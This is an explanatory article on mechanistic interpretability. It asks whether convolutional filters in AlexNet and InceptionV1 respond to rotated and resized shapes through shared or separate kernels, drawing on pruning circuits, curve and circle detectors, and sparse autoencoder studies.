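# Separate or shared subcircuits: how a convolutional filter responds to rotated and resized shapes

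## Filters, subcircuits and the question of separate or shared wiring

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises what is in an image by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many pattern detectors, called filters, which take their input from the layer before. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and lines, and those in later layers respond to curves, circles, fur or heads. These patterns emerge during training rather than being programmed in, as a procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, using many labelled photographs.

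A filter that responds to a shape often responds to it at several rotations and sizes. The network may use one set of connections for every version of the shape, or a different set for each version, all ending at the same filter. The response alone does not show which. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what procedure a trained network carries out. Researchers can investigate it for a single filter by keeping only the connections that one version of the shape needs, switching off the rest, and checking whether the filter still responds to the other versions.

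Most of this work uses two older networks, AlexNet and InceptionV1, both trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, three further layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. InceptionV1 followed a few years later and has many more layers. It splits into several parallel paths and joins them again, whereas AlexNet is a single chain from input to output.

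### What a convolutional layer computes

A kernel is a grid of weights that is applied to a patch of an image by multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it and adding up the products. For example, if a kernel has three rows that each read −1, 2, −1, and a three-by-three patch contains a bright vertical line one pixel wide (value 1) down the middle of a dark background (value 0), the total is 6. *E(2)-Equivariant Features in Machine Learning for Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies* (2024) describes convolution as repeating this sum at every patch of the image. The totals form a new grid with one value for each position.

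A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a later layer receives as many channels as the layer before it has filters. A filter therefore needs one kernel per input channel. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the whole operation as

$$A^{l}_{c} = \sum_{k=1}^{C} w^{l}_{c,k} * A^{l-1}_{k} + b^{l}_{c}$$

Here $A^{l-1}_{k}$ is channel $k$ of the input to layer $l$, $w^{l}_{c,k}$ is the kernel that connects input channel $k$ to output channel $c$, the star stands for convolution, and $C$ is the number of input channels. Each kernel produces one map. The filter adds these maps position by position, then adds a single constant, the bias $b^{l}_{c}$. The result, $A^{l}_{c}$, is the filter's activation map.

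A kernel is a small grid of weights joining one input channel to one output channel, and a filter is all the kernels that feed one output channel, plus the bias. Usage varies in the literature, and Krizhevsky and colleagues use "kernel" for the whole block of weights that Hamblin and colleagues call a filter. The narrower meaning matters for the experiment because the kernel is the unit that the experimenter removes. In the original AlexNet, each filter of the fourth convolutional layer has 192 kernels of nine weights each, so different kernels could do different jobs.

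After each convolution, AlexNet applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value in the map with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In a network built from convolutions alone, the effects of removing several kernels from the same layer would add up, although kernels in successive layers would still depend on one another because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. With the ReLU, even kernels in the same layer interact, because one that pushes a value below zero can hide another's effect, so the only safe way to learn what a reduced network does is to run it.

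One value in an activation map depends on a limited patch of the original image, its receptive field. The patch grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a single-chain network:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values and shrink the map, count as layers too. With AlexNet's published sizes the formula gives 11 pixels for the first convolutional layer and 131 for the fourth, out of an input 224 pixels wide. Not all of those pixels matter equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls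 off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Anyone who tests a filter with larger and larger circles should keep this in mind, since the outline of a large circle lies near the edge of the field, where any pattern has less effect.

### Why shifts come free and rotations do not

Move the vertical line five pixels to the right and the same kernel gives the same total of 6, five places further along the map. The network needs no extra weights for this. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the short proof. Let $f$ be the image, $\psi$ the kernel and $t$ the shift. The value at position $x$ for the shifted image is

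$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,\psi(y-x) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi(y-(x-t))$$

The right-hand side is the value that the original image produced at position $x-t$. The two sides differ only in that $y$ has been renamed $y+t$. In a real network the result holds only approximately, because of image edges, strides and pooling. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so a shift of one or two pixels is less than one whole step in its maps.

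If the line is turned until it is horizontal, the middle row of the patch contributes −1 + 2 − 1 and the other rows contribute nothing, so the total is 0 and the kernel no longer detects the line. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a kernel gives the same map as convolving the original image with the kernel turned the opposite way and then rotating the result. The response would stay the same only if the kernel looked the same after the turn, and most kernels do not. Resizing causes a similar failure. A vertical line three pixels wide fills the whole patch with ones, so the total at its centre is again 0, and the response does not exceed 3 anywhere on the map. Shrinking an image also destroys detail, which no later computation can restore.

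Designers can build a network to handle rotation and changes of scale, which ordinary convolution does not. Cohen and Welling apply each filter in several orientations with shared weights, and *Warped Convolutions* (2016) applies a fixed distortion to the image before an ordinary convolution, so that rotation and changes of scale become shifts. AlexNet does neither. The common substitute is to train on altered copies of the images, but *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that this uses up capacity and doesn't guarantee that the network will handle the changes. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the original AlexNet's training set with shifted crops, mirror images and colour changes, but not with rotated copies. If one of its filters responds to a shape at many rotations, the network learned the wiring for that from the photographs, and the architecture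 did not dictate its form.

A right-angled corner is a partial exception. It consists of a horizontal line and a vertical line, and after a quarter turn it still does, with one of the lines in a different place. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that kernels for the two lines could serve all four quarter turns of the corner, because convolution accounts for the displacement. This would not work for a quarter of a circle, because a quarter turn changes the range of directions its edge runs through.

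Two terms describe what a response does when the input changes. A response is equivariant if it changes in a matching, predictable way, and invariant if it stays the same. In symbols, a mapping $\Phi$ from images to responses is equivariant when

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x)$$

where $T_g$ transforms the image $x$ and $T'_g$ is the corresponding transformation of the responses. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing.

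InceptionV1 has examples of both equivariance and invariance. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. When a curve rotates, the activity passes from one detector to another, so the family is approximately equivariant although no single member is. In a later part of the same network, a filter for dog heads combines inputs from detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. It responds to either, so it is invariant to mirror reflection. Real filters are rarely exactly invariant, and "tolerant" is often the better word.

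### Two circle detectors with identical responses

The dog-head filter gets its invariance by adding up separate inputs. Olah and colleagues found circle detectors in InceptionV1 that appear to work the same way, with curve detectors of different orientations feeding one filter. But a filter could produce the same responses in another way, and two imagined detectors show the difference. A full circle looks the same when rotated, so the useful test shapes are arcs of the circle.

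Suppose images are white drawings on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The *four-arc detector* has two layers. Its first layer has four filters, for the top, right, bottom and left quarters of a circle. Each has a single kernel with the weight $1/N$ on the $N$ pixels of its quarter and zero everywhere else. The final filter adds their outputs through four kernels, each a single weight of 1. The *ring detector* has one filter in its first layer, with the same weight $1/N$ on every pixel of the whole circle, and one kernel that passes the output on.

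The two detectors give the same response to every possible image, so testing them on more images can't show which is which. Sums over the four quarters of a circle add up to the sum over the whole circle, and since no pixel or weight is negative, the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Both detectors give 1 for a top arc, a left arc or an arc halfway between two quarters, and 4 for a complete circle.

Removing kernels shows whether a filter's wiring is separate or shared. If we set to zero every kernel that does not contribute to the response to the top arc, the four-arc detector keeps two of its eight kernels. The ring detector keeps both of its kernels, because its response to the top arc uses both.

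| Test image | Either detector, intact | Four-arc detector, top-arc kernels only | Ring detector, top-arc kernels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top arc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arc halfway between top and right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right arc | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete circle | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Hamblin and colleagues set out the same reasoning for a filter that responds to both cats and cars. If the filter detects some hidden feature that the two kinds of picture share, no one can isolate the computation for cats alone, because it is also the computation for cars. If the filter instead joins two unrelated detectors, each has distinct kernels, and pruning should find them. They then applied the method to arcs, using a filter in AlexNet that responds to concentric circles.

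Hamblin and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of kernels that approximately reproduces a filter's responses to a broad set of images. One filter in AlexNet's third layer has 12,864 kernels leading up to it, and they found a circuit of 13 kernels that closely tracked its responses across 2,000 photographs. A subcircuit is a smaller subset that reproduces the response to one image or one group of images, such as the top arc. In both cases, each kernel either keeps its trained weights or is set to zero. The reduced network is not retrained, so every weight it uses was already in the full network.

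The imagined detectors are tidier than anything in a trained network, where wiring can look shared or separate depending on how far back the subcircuit is traced and how small the removed pieces are. A filter might have a single incoming kernel for arcs of every rotation, which looks like shared wiring, while the earlier filter feeding that kernel adds up four separate arc detectors. Only tracing the subcircuit back to the pixels would reveal this. Piece size matters even for the ring detector's one large kernel, because different weights within it meet the top and left arcs. An experimenter who removed single weights would find them separate. "Shared" in this kind of experiment means that the same kernels are used, and removing smaller pieces could lead to a different conclusion about the same filter.

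### Tolerance, separability and modularity

Rotation tolerance, separability and modularity are different claims that are easily confused. Rotation tolerance concerns only a filter's outputs, and the two imagined detectors are equally tolerant. Separability concerns the kernels behind that one filter, whose subcircuits are separable if each keeps its own response, loses the other's, and shares few kernels with the other. The four-arc detector meets this description and the ring detector does not. Modularity means that the whole network's connections fall into groups that work largely independently of one another.

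Separable subcircuits in one filter are weak evidence that a network is modular, because other filters usually use the same kernels. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors that feed circle detectors also feed detectors for a related pattern of curves, the evolute. In the original AlexNet, the output of any one filter in the third convolutional layer goes to 192 filters in the fourth. Two subcircuits can therefore share almost nothing within the circle detector's circuit while each overlaps heavily with the circuits of other filters. A lack of separable subcircuits doesn't show that a network isn't modular either, since it could contain a self-contained module for circles that worked like the ring detector, with no separable arcs inside it. The dispute between modular and distributed accounts of vision is about the whole network, so a pruning result for one filter is only indirect evidence.

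## Choosing a unit and mapping its response to rotation and size

The pruning test works backwards from a single filter, which much of the literature calls a unit or a neuron, so it needs a unit that responds to many versions of a shape on its own. Trained networks often divide the versions among a family of units instead. For example, one unit may respond to curves that open upwards and another to curves that open to the left. Different kernels feed into these two units, so their subcircuits differ at the last step no matter how many earlier connections they share. Comparing those subcircuits would not show whether one detector uses the same connections for every rotation.

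An experimenter can tell the two arrangements apart by measuring a unit's response surface. To do this, they draw a shape at many rotations and sizes, record the unit's activation for each drawing, and plot the activations on a grid with rotation on one axis and size on the other. A unit that tolerates rotation produces a ridge across all the rotations, while a member of a family produces a bump around one rotation and the other members produce bumps around different ones.

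### A family of ten curve detectors

The best-studied family is the ten curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe in InceptionV1. They are in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer, and each responds to curves with a wide range of radii. Their preferred orientations are spaced unevenly, with two large gaps and several smaller ones, whereas even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart.

Members of the same research group ran experiments to check that these units really detect curves, looking most closely at channel 379 of the layer, written 3b:379. In one experiment, they rotated photographs that activate a curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each detector's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one detector stopped responding, another started.

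Photographs do not come with labels for orientation and radius, so the group also drew its own curves and varied orientation and curvature separately. The best of these simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour of the curve or filling it in made little difference.

A unit that responds strongly to curves might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. Curve detectors do respond somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. The group therefore also drew angles made of two straight lines and rotated them. The response surface showed two streaks of activation, one for each side of the angle, at the rotations where that side lined up with the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the streaks met, because there the angle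 looked most like the curve. As the group rounded off the corner in steps, the peak rose at every step and the area between the streaks filled in. A unit that only needed an edge in the right direction would not respond more strongly to rounder shapes.

To test whether 3b:379 also detects curves in ordinary photographs, one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into clear curves, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, and unrelated images. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so a purely random sample would have included hardly any strong responses. The sample instead contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with clear curves producing the highest activations and curves facing the wrong way producing the most negative values before the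 ReLU.

The weaker responses are harder to interpret. When each activation is weighted by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because pictures of the inputs that excited the unit showed faint curves in many images the labeller had marked as unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the unit's own inputs. Labels from a second person who had not seen those pictures would have been stronger evidence.

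These experiments are good evidence that 3b:379 is a curve detector, but they also show that it is the wrong unit for a test of rotation, because it responds to one range of orientations and other units respond to the rest. It would be a reasonable choice for a test of size, because it responds to both tight and wide curves.

Units other than curve detectors also respond selectively to orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the layer before mixed3b that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other. The test images placed two textures side by side and varied both the rotation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Varying the ratio helped check that the result for rotation did not depend on one arbitrary choice of texture. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen together covered the full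 circle. The same article found a similar family in an early layer of AlexNet, so someone working with that network cannot assume that a unit tolerates rotation either.

Family membership is partly a matter of judgement. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, but describes these groups as ad hoc and human-made. Olah and colleagues suspect that only some of them are real, and add that a family can lack a member or include one with slightly different wiring. Some families also repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. An experimenter who finds one rotated partner for a unit should therefore measure the whole range of rotations before drawing conclusions about the rest of the family.

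### How finely to sample the response surface

With orientation on the horizontal axis and curvature increasing down the vertical axis, a curve detector's strong responses form a triangle. It is narrow at the top, where the test curves are almost straight, and wide at the bottom. The triangle widens because an arc's direction changes along its length, and a tighter arc of the same length turns further. An arc 30 pixels long turns through about 29 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels and about 115 degrees if its radius is 15. The tighter arc therefore contains a piece with the detector's preferred orientation over a wider range of rotations. At the extremes, a straight line has only one orientation and a complete circle contains all of them.

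The width of a unit's response along the rotation axis depends on the size of the test shape as well as on the unit, so a measurement at one size does not apply at another. Small, strongly curved shapes can make an orientation-selective unit look rotation-tolerant. Short arcs that turn through a limited angle are a fairer test, and sizes are easier to compare if every arc covers the same fraction of its circle.

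The triangles also contain thin streaks, which the group described as wisps. Along these streaks, a change in orientation or curvature barely visible to a person shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The group found the same fragility as early as the second layer. Some of it may come from the drawings themselves, because a very small rotation changes which pixels a thin line covers.

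Nobody can measure a unit's response to every possible image, so experimenters measure a slice, such as the one defined by rotation and size. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) explains that a slice is informative about the rest only if the response is fairly smooth. Wang and Ponce, in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, study the same problem through level sets, the sets of images that give equal activation. On a plot of rotation against size, a unit that is fully invariant to rotation would have contour lines parallel to the rotation axis. Abrupt streaks in the response break up the contours, and a coarse grid can miss these streaks or make one chance high value look like a preference.

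The width of the bumps determines how closely the test orientations must be spaced. Many curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation of 3b:379 leave the unit close to zero, so testing every 45 degrees would give only one or two points on each detector's bump, too few to show its shape. *IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation in vision transformers (a newer type of network that divides the image into square patches), used striped patterns at 36 orientations, four stripe positions and five frequencies. The orientations were 5 degrees apart, because stripes repeat after half a turn. A curve repeats only after a full turn, so it would need 72 drawings per size at the same spacing. The study also kept the stripes wide enough for the network's patches to represent them, since stripes that are too fine show up as a false, coarser pattern.

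Even sampling every 5 degrees misses some streaks. A sensible procedure is to cover the whole range at a moderate spacing, sample more finely around the peaks, and repeat the important measurements with the shape shifted by a pixel or two. If the activation at a chosen rotation drops sharply after such a shift, that image is a poor starting point for pruning, because the resulting subcircuit may depend on how that one image happened to be drawn.

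Drawn shapes also need comparing with photographs. A response of 24 standard deviations is far outside the unit's normal range, and the network may produce it in a way that ordinary images never require. Drawn shapes can also miss part of what a unit responds to. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested a network with simple shapes from experiments on V4, an area of the brain's visual cortex, and found units whose responses fitted a model of curvature preference. But the best natural images excited those units more than the simple shapes did. Drawn curves alone can be misleading for 4a:406, a unit in the layer after mixed3b. On those curves it looks like a detector for upward curves with odd extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it makes more sense as a detector for tilted circles.

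### Why copies of different sizes sit in different layers

Rotated copies of a feature usually lie in the same layer, but Olah and colleagues found that copies of different sizes usually lie in different layers. Circle detectors are the clearest example. The third convolutional layer of InceptionV1 has a single detector for very tiny circles, the next layer has several for small circles, and later layers have detectors for large ones. This is consistent with receptive fields growing with depth, since a small field cannot cover the outline of a large circle.

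Curve detectors follow a similar progression across four consecutive layers. The earliest ones respond to several small, nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The group thinks these early detectors help later ones tolerate many radii. In the two layers before mixed3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, an effect the group calls echoes. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. A rotation test over only half a circle could therefore miss a second, weaker peak in the response of the earlier layers.

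For a pruning experiment, the experimenter can therefore look for a family of rotated units by comparing channels in the same layer, but finding a family of resized units also requires comparing channels in neighbouring layers. Raw activations in different layers are on different scales, and dividing each activation by its standard deviation over photographs, as in the curve experiments, makes them comparable. No single layer is likely to contain a unit that covers every size, so a test of size tolerance can only cover the range that the chosen unit handles.

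### Features spread over several filters

The candidates so far have all been single filters, but later work suggests that a single filter is often a poor choice, because networks can represent more features than they have filters by representing each feature with a particular combination of them. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a filter may help represent several features and respond to unrelated images.

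A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes the list of activations $x$ that a layer produces at one position in an image and approximates it as

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, the proportions in which the filters are active together, and a strength $f_i(x)$ in this image. The term $b$ is a constant. There are more features than filters. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time.

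In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the first five layers, training each autoencoder on 5 billion activations. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as filters and took its input from the part of the layer that contains most of the curve detectors. Gorton then repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the new features. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The network already represented curves at those orientations through combinations of filters that did not individually look like curve detectors.

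Gorton also examined 3b:359, a filter that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each responded to one of the curves, and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the third was a flaw in the decomposition. Because a filter like 3b:359 responds to two rotations of a shape, it would appear to qualify for the pruning test. But if pruning found separate kernels for the two rotations, the cause could be two unrelated features that share the filter, and the result would not show how a network builds a detector that tolerates rotation.

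Gorton presented these results as early examples, without a systematic test. A later experiment on the whole of mixed3b found that even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the part of the layer originally analyzed. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so the problem affects them less than most, but some features must still have been hidden. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

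### Learning all the rotations together

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features, and someone has to identify which ones are rotated copies of others. Later that year, Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built this search into the training. The method extends crosscoders, autoencoders that learn one set of features for several layers or networks at once. A group crosscoder uses transformed versions of the same image in place of the different layers.

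Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images, which gives a group $G$ of 32 transformations. For an image $I$, let $a(I)$ be the activations of mixed3b at one point. The input and the target are

$$x_0 = a(I), \qquad x = [\,a(gI) : g \in G\,]$$

The target $x$ consists of 32 blocks of activations, one for each version of the image. The position moves with the image, so that every block describes the same piece of the scene, and all the positions lie inside a circle to avoid the edges. The crosscoder sees only $x_0$ and has to predict all 32 blocks:

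$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x_0)|\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2\Big)$$

where $X$ is the set of examples. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the penalty that keeps most features inactive, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The column $W_{d,i}$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$. It has 32 blocks too, and each records what the feature adds to the layer's activations for one version of the image.

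To compare two features $i$ and $j$, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one of them and takes the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos\big(W_{d,i},\; g(W_{d,j})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A simplified case with four rotations shows why rearranging the blocks helps. Suppose one feature has the blocks A, B, C, D and another has B, C, D, A, where the letters stand for perpendicular vectors of equal length. Comparing the features directly gives a cosine of 0. Shifting the second feature's blocks by one place gives 1, which shows that the second feature is a rotated copy of the first.

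When Gorton grouped the features by this measure, the clusters largely matched the families people had found by hand and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Comparing the blocks within one feature also reveals its symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, whereas a line feature also matched after 180 degrees. The same comparison could be used to look for rotation tolerance, since a fully tolerant feature would have 16 nearly identical rotation blocks. The published version covers only rotation and reflection, but Gorton mentions scaling as a possible extension.

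### How many curve detectors are there?

Later research has made the number of units in a family look less certain. Such families also occur outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors among the sparse-autoencoder features in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range.

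But a sparse autoencoder can divide a continuous range into almost any number of pieces. In an experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), the data were points on a circle. The autoencoder kept reducing its training loss by covering the circle with more and narrower features, and the improvement levelled off only after dozens of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this pattern tiling. Orientation is also circular, so the additional curve detectors that Gorton found may be real in the sense that the network represents those orientations, while their exact number depends on the size of the autoencoder.

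One approach is to separate a shape from its rotation. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) trains an autoencoder to give an image the same code at every rotation, and a single matrix to predict how the activations change when the image turns. The paper tests the matrix on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network without convolutions, using artificial images of shapes. The matrix accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the activations of the rotated images. In the same tests, classifiers using the new codes identified shapes, positions and orientations more accurately on average than classifiers using ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders. The rotations were quarter turns, which move every pixel exactly onto a pixel position, so finer rotations could be harder to predict.

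Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and treat all the curve detectors as parts of one feature. Their method groups directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. The size of a block's activity gives the strength of the feature, and the pattern within the block gives its variant. They trained a version with 16 directions per block on InceptionV1, then gave the network drawings of curves at every orientation. A single block stayed active throughout, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

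Fel and colleagues then split the loop into components that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The first component distinguishes every orientation, and the second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. They suggest that detectors which repeat after half a turn use the second component. They conclude that single filters and sparse-autoencoder features both give a fractured view of one continuous representation, and that the many separate curve features are a product of the autoencoder.

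That conclusion is about how best to describe the layer's activations. A method that favours blocks will tend to group related directions, although it is still informative that one block covered every orientation. The conclusion doesn't show that the network computes all the orientations with the same kernels. Whichever description is better, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b are separate filters with separate incoming kernels. Pruning towards the whole block, or towards one sparse-autoencoder feature, would mean including the kernels entering every filter that contributes to it, and the result would depend on how the autoencoder had divided up the layer. A single filter that responds at many rotations avoids both complications, provided that tests with photographs and with drawn shapes give the same result about what it detects.

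## Predicting the answer from the network's weights

Once an experimenter has found a filter that responds to a shape at many rotations, they can use the weights of its incoming kernels to make a rough prediction of the pruning results. Writing the prediction down before pruning is useful because an experimenter can easily explain almost any amount of overlap between two subcircuits after seeing it.

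If a kernel weight is positive, activity in the input channel at that position raises the filter's output (excitation), and if it is negative, the activity lowers the output (inhibition). First-layer weights are easy to interpret because their inputs are pixels, but interpreting a weight in a later layer requires knowing what the input filter detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 filters quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Interpretations of circle detectors, which are in those layers, are therefore more reliable than interpretations of most later filters.

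*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in the five-by-five grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The later detector is therefore most active when the early one detects short pieces of curve at successive points along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point along the same curve. For a later detector turned by 90 degrees, the whole arrangement of weights turns by the same angle.

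### From rotated units to a tolerant one

In the curve example, both the inputs and the output have a preferred orientation, but Olah and colleagues also traced circuits in which oriented inputs feed an output that has none. In the earliest one, line detectors feed a small circle detector and a detector for lines that spread out from a point. A circle's outline runs at right angles to its radius, whereas spreading lines run along the radius, so a vertical-line detector should excite the circle detector from the left and right of the centre, and the spreading-line detector from above and below. For a horizontal-line detector, these positions are rotated by a quarter turn. A vertical line directly above the centre does not fit a circle, so a negative weight there would make the circle detector more selective.

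The same arrangement recurs with curves in three successive layers. Small curves feed a small circle detector in the fourth layer, mixed3a. Medium curves feed a medium detector in mixed3b for evolutes, which are patterns of curves that face away from the middle. Large curves feed both a large circle detector and a large evolute detector in mixed4a. A detector for the top arc of a circle should excite the circle unit when the arc lies above the centre, and a detector for the right arc should excite it when the arc lies to the right. A curve that bends away from the centre is evidence against a circle and for an evolute, so the weights should have opposite signs for the two units.

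Some algebra shows why this wiring produces tolerance and why it should also split by rotation. Suppose $n$ input filters detect the same curve at orientations $\delta$ apart, covering the full circle. Let $A_k(\theta)$ be the map that input filter $k$ produces when the test shape has rotation $\theta$, and let $w_k$ be the kernel from that filter to the tolerant unit. Writing $\langle w, A\rangle$ for multiplying two grids position by position and adding up the products, the unit's total at the centre of the shape, before the ReLU, is

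$$z(\theta) = b + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \langle w_k, A_k(\theta)\rangle$$

Let $R$ turn a grid by $\delta$. If the inputs and the kernels are exact rotated copies, then $A_k(\theta) = R^k A_0(\theta - k\delta)$ and $w_k = R^k w_0$. Turning both grids by the same amount leaves the sum of their products unchanged, so

$$z(\theta) = b + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \langle w_0, A_0(\theta - k\delta)\rangle$$

When the shape turns by $\delta$, each term moves to the next input filter and the total stays the same. But a curve detector is active only near its preferred orientation, so at any given rotation most terms are zero. With four inputs 90 degrees apart, the top arc uses $w_0$ and the right arc uses $w_1$, as in the imagined four-arc detector. Pruning should therefore keep different kernels for arcs at well-separated rotations.

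In real families, the members' responses overlap, so an arc between two preferred orientations activates both kernels. The overlap between two subcircuits should therefore fall gradually as the difference in rotation grows.

The subcircuits should also overlap more in layers closer to the pixels. The top-arc and right-arc detectors have separate incoming kernels, but both may take input from the same line detectors, whose own incoming kernels could belong to both subcircuits. Near the pixels, subcircuits for arcs half a turn apart may also overlap more than those for arcs a quarter turn apart, because the top and bottom of a circle both contain nearly horizontal lines.

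The same reasoning gives a different prediction for size. Each curve detector in mixed3b responds to a wide range of radii, so a slightly larger circle can activate the same detectors at positions further from the centre. The circle unit then uses different weights within the same kernels. Because the experimenter removes whole kernels, subcircuits for two similar sizes should overlap much more than those for two distant rotations. A large change in size could still activate other curve detectors.

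### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is deeper and combines mirror images instead of rotations. *Zoom In* describes two mirrored pathways that run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Units for a head with a neck, for example, respond to the head only on the correct side. The pathways then feed into units that respond to heads facing either direction.

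The kernels where the two pathways meet are roughly mirror images. Each has positive weights extending from the centre in a different direction, so that the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit also behaves a little like an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

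The pose-tolerant unit could have had a simpler design, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, wherever they were. Heads facing in either direction would then have used the same kernels. The two pathways show that training can produce separate wiring even when shared wiring would be easier to build. But parts of a head also influence the later detectors through more direct connections that bypass both pathways. A pruning experiment on this unit should therefore find a partial split, with separate kernels in the pathways and shared kernels in the direct connections.

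The inhibitory kernels are harder to predict. For a picture of a left-facing head, inhibiting the right-facing pathway affects the response only if something in the picture would otherwise activate that pathway. A subcircuit for that picture could omit those kernels and still give the right response, although the full network needs them for other pictures.

Olah also tested the circuit by removing the right-facing detector for a head with a neck, which caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is good evidence that the network uses the pathway, but the effect was on the network's final label, and the experiment did not isolate the kernels that produce the pose-tolerant unit's response.

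### When the weights on a diagram are not kernels

There is a complication in carrying the prediction over to a pruning experiment on InceptionV1. Many of its filters, including the curve detectors, sit in branches where one convolution first reduces the layer's channels to a small number, called a bottleneck, and a second convolution applies the three-by-three or five-by-five kernels. The weights in the published diagrams are the product of the two steps:

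$$W_{k \to c} = \sum_m u_{m,k}\, v_{c,m}$$

Here $u_{m,k}$ is the single weight from input filter $k$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $v_{c,m}$ is the kernel from that channel to output filter $c$. *Zoom In* notes that multiplying them ignores a ReLU between them.

In the formula, the grids for different orientations are also mixtures of the same few kernels $v_{c,m}$. Two curve detectors can therefore have different grids in the diagram even though their signals pass through the same five-by-five kernels. The separate wiring would then lie in the single weights $u_{m,k}$, and someone who pruned only the five-by-five kernels might conclude that the wiring was shared.

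AlexNet has no such bottlenecks, so pruning removes the same kernels that a person reads, and the prediction applies more directly. But the prediction assumes that AlexNet builds circles in a similar way. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors in AlexNet and three other networks, but calls the evidence that features and circuits recur across networks anecdotal.

### Curve detectors built by hand

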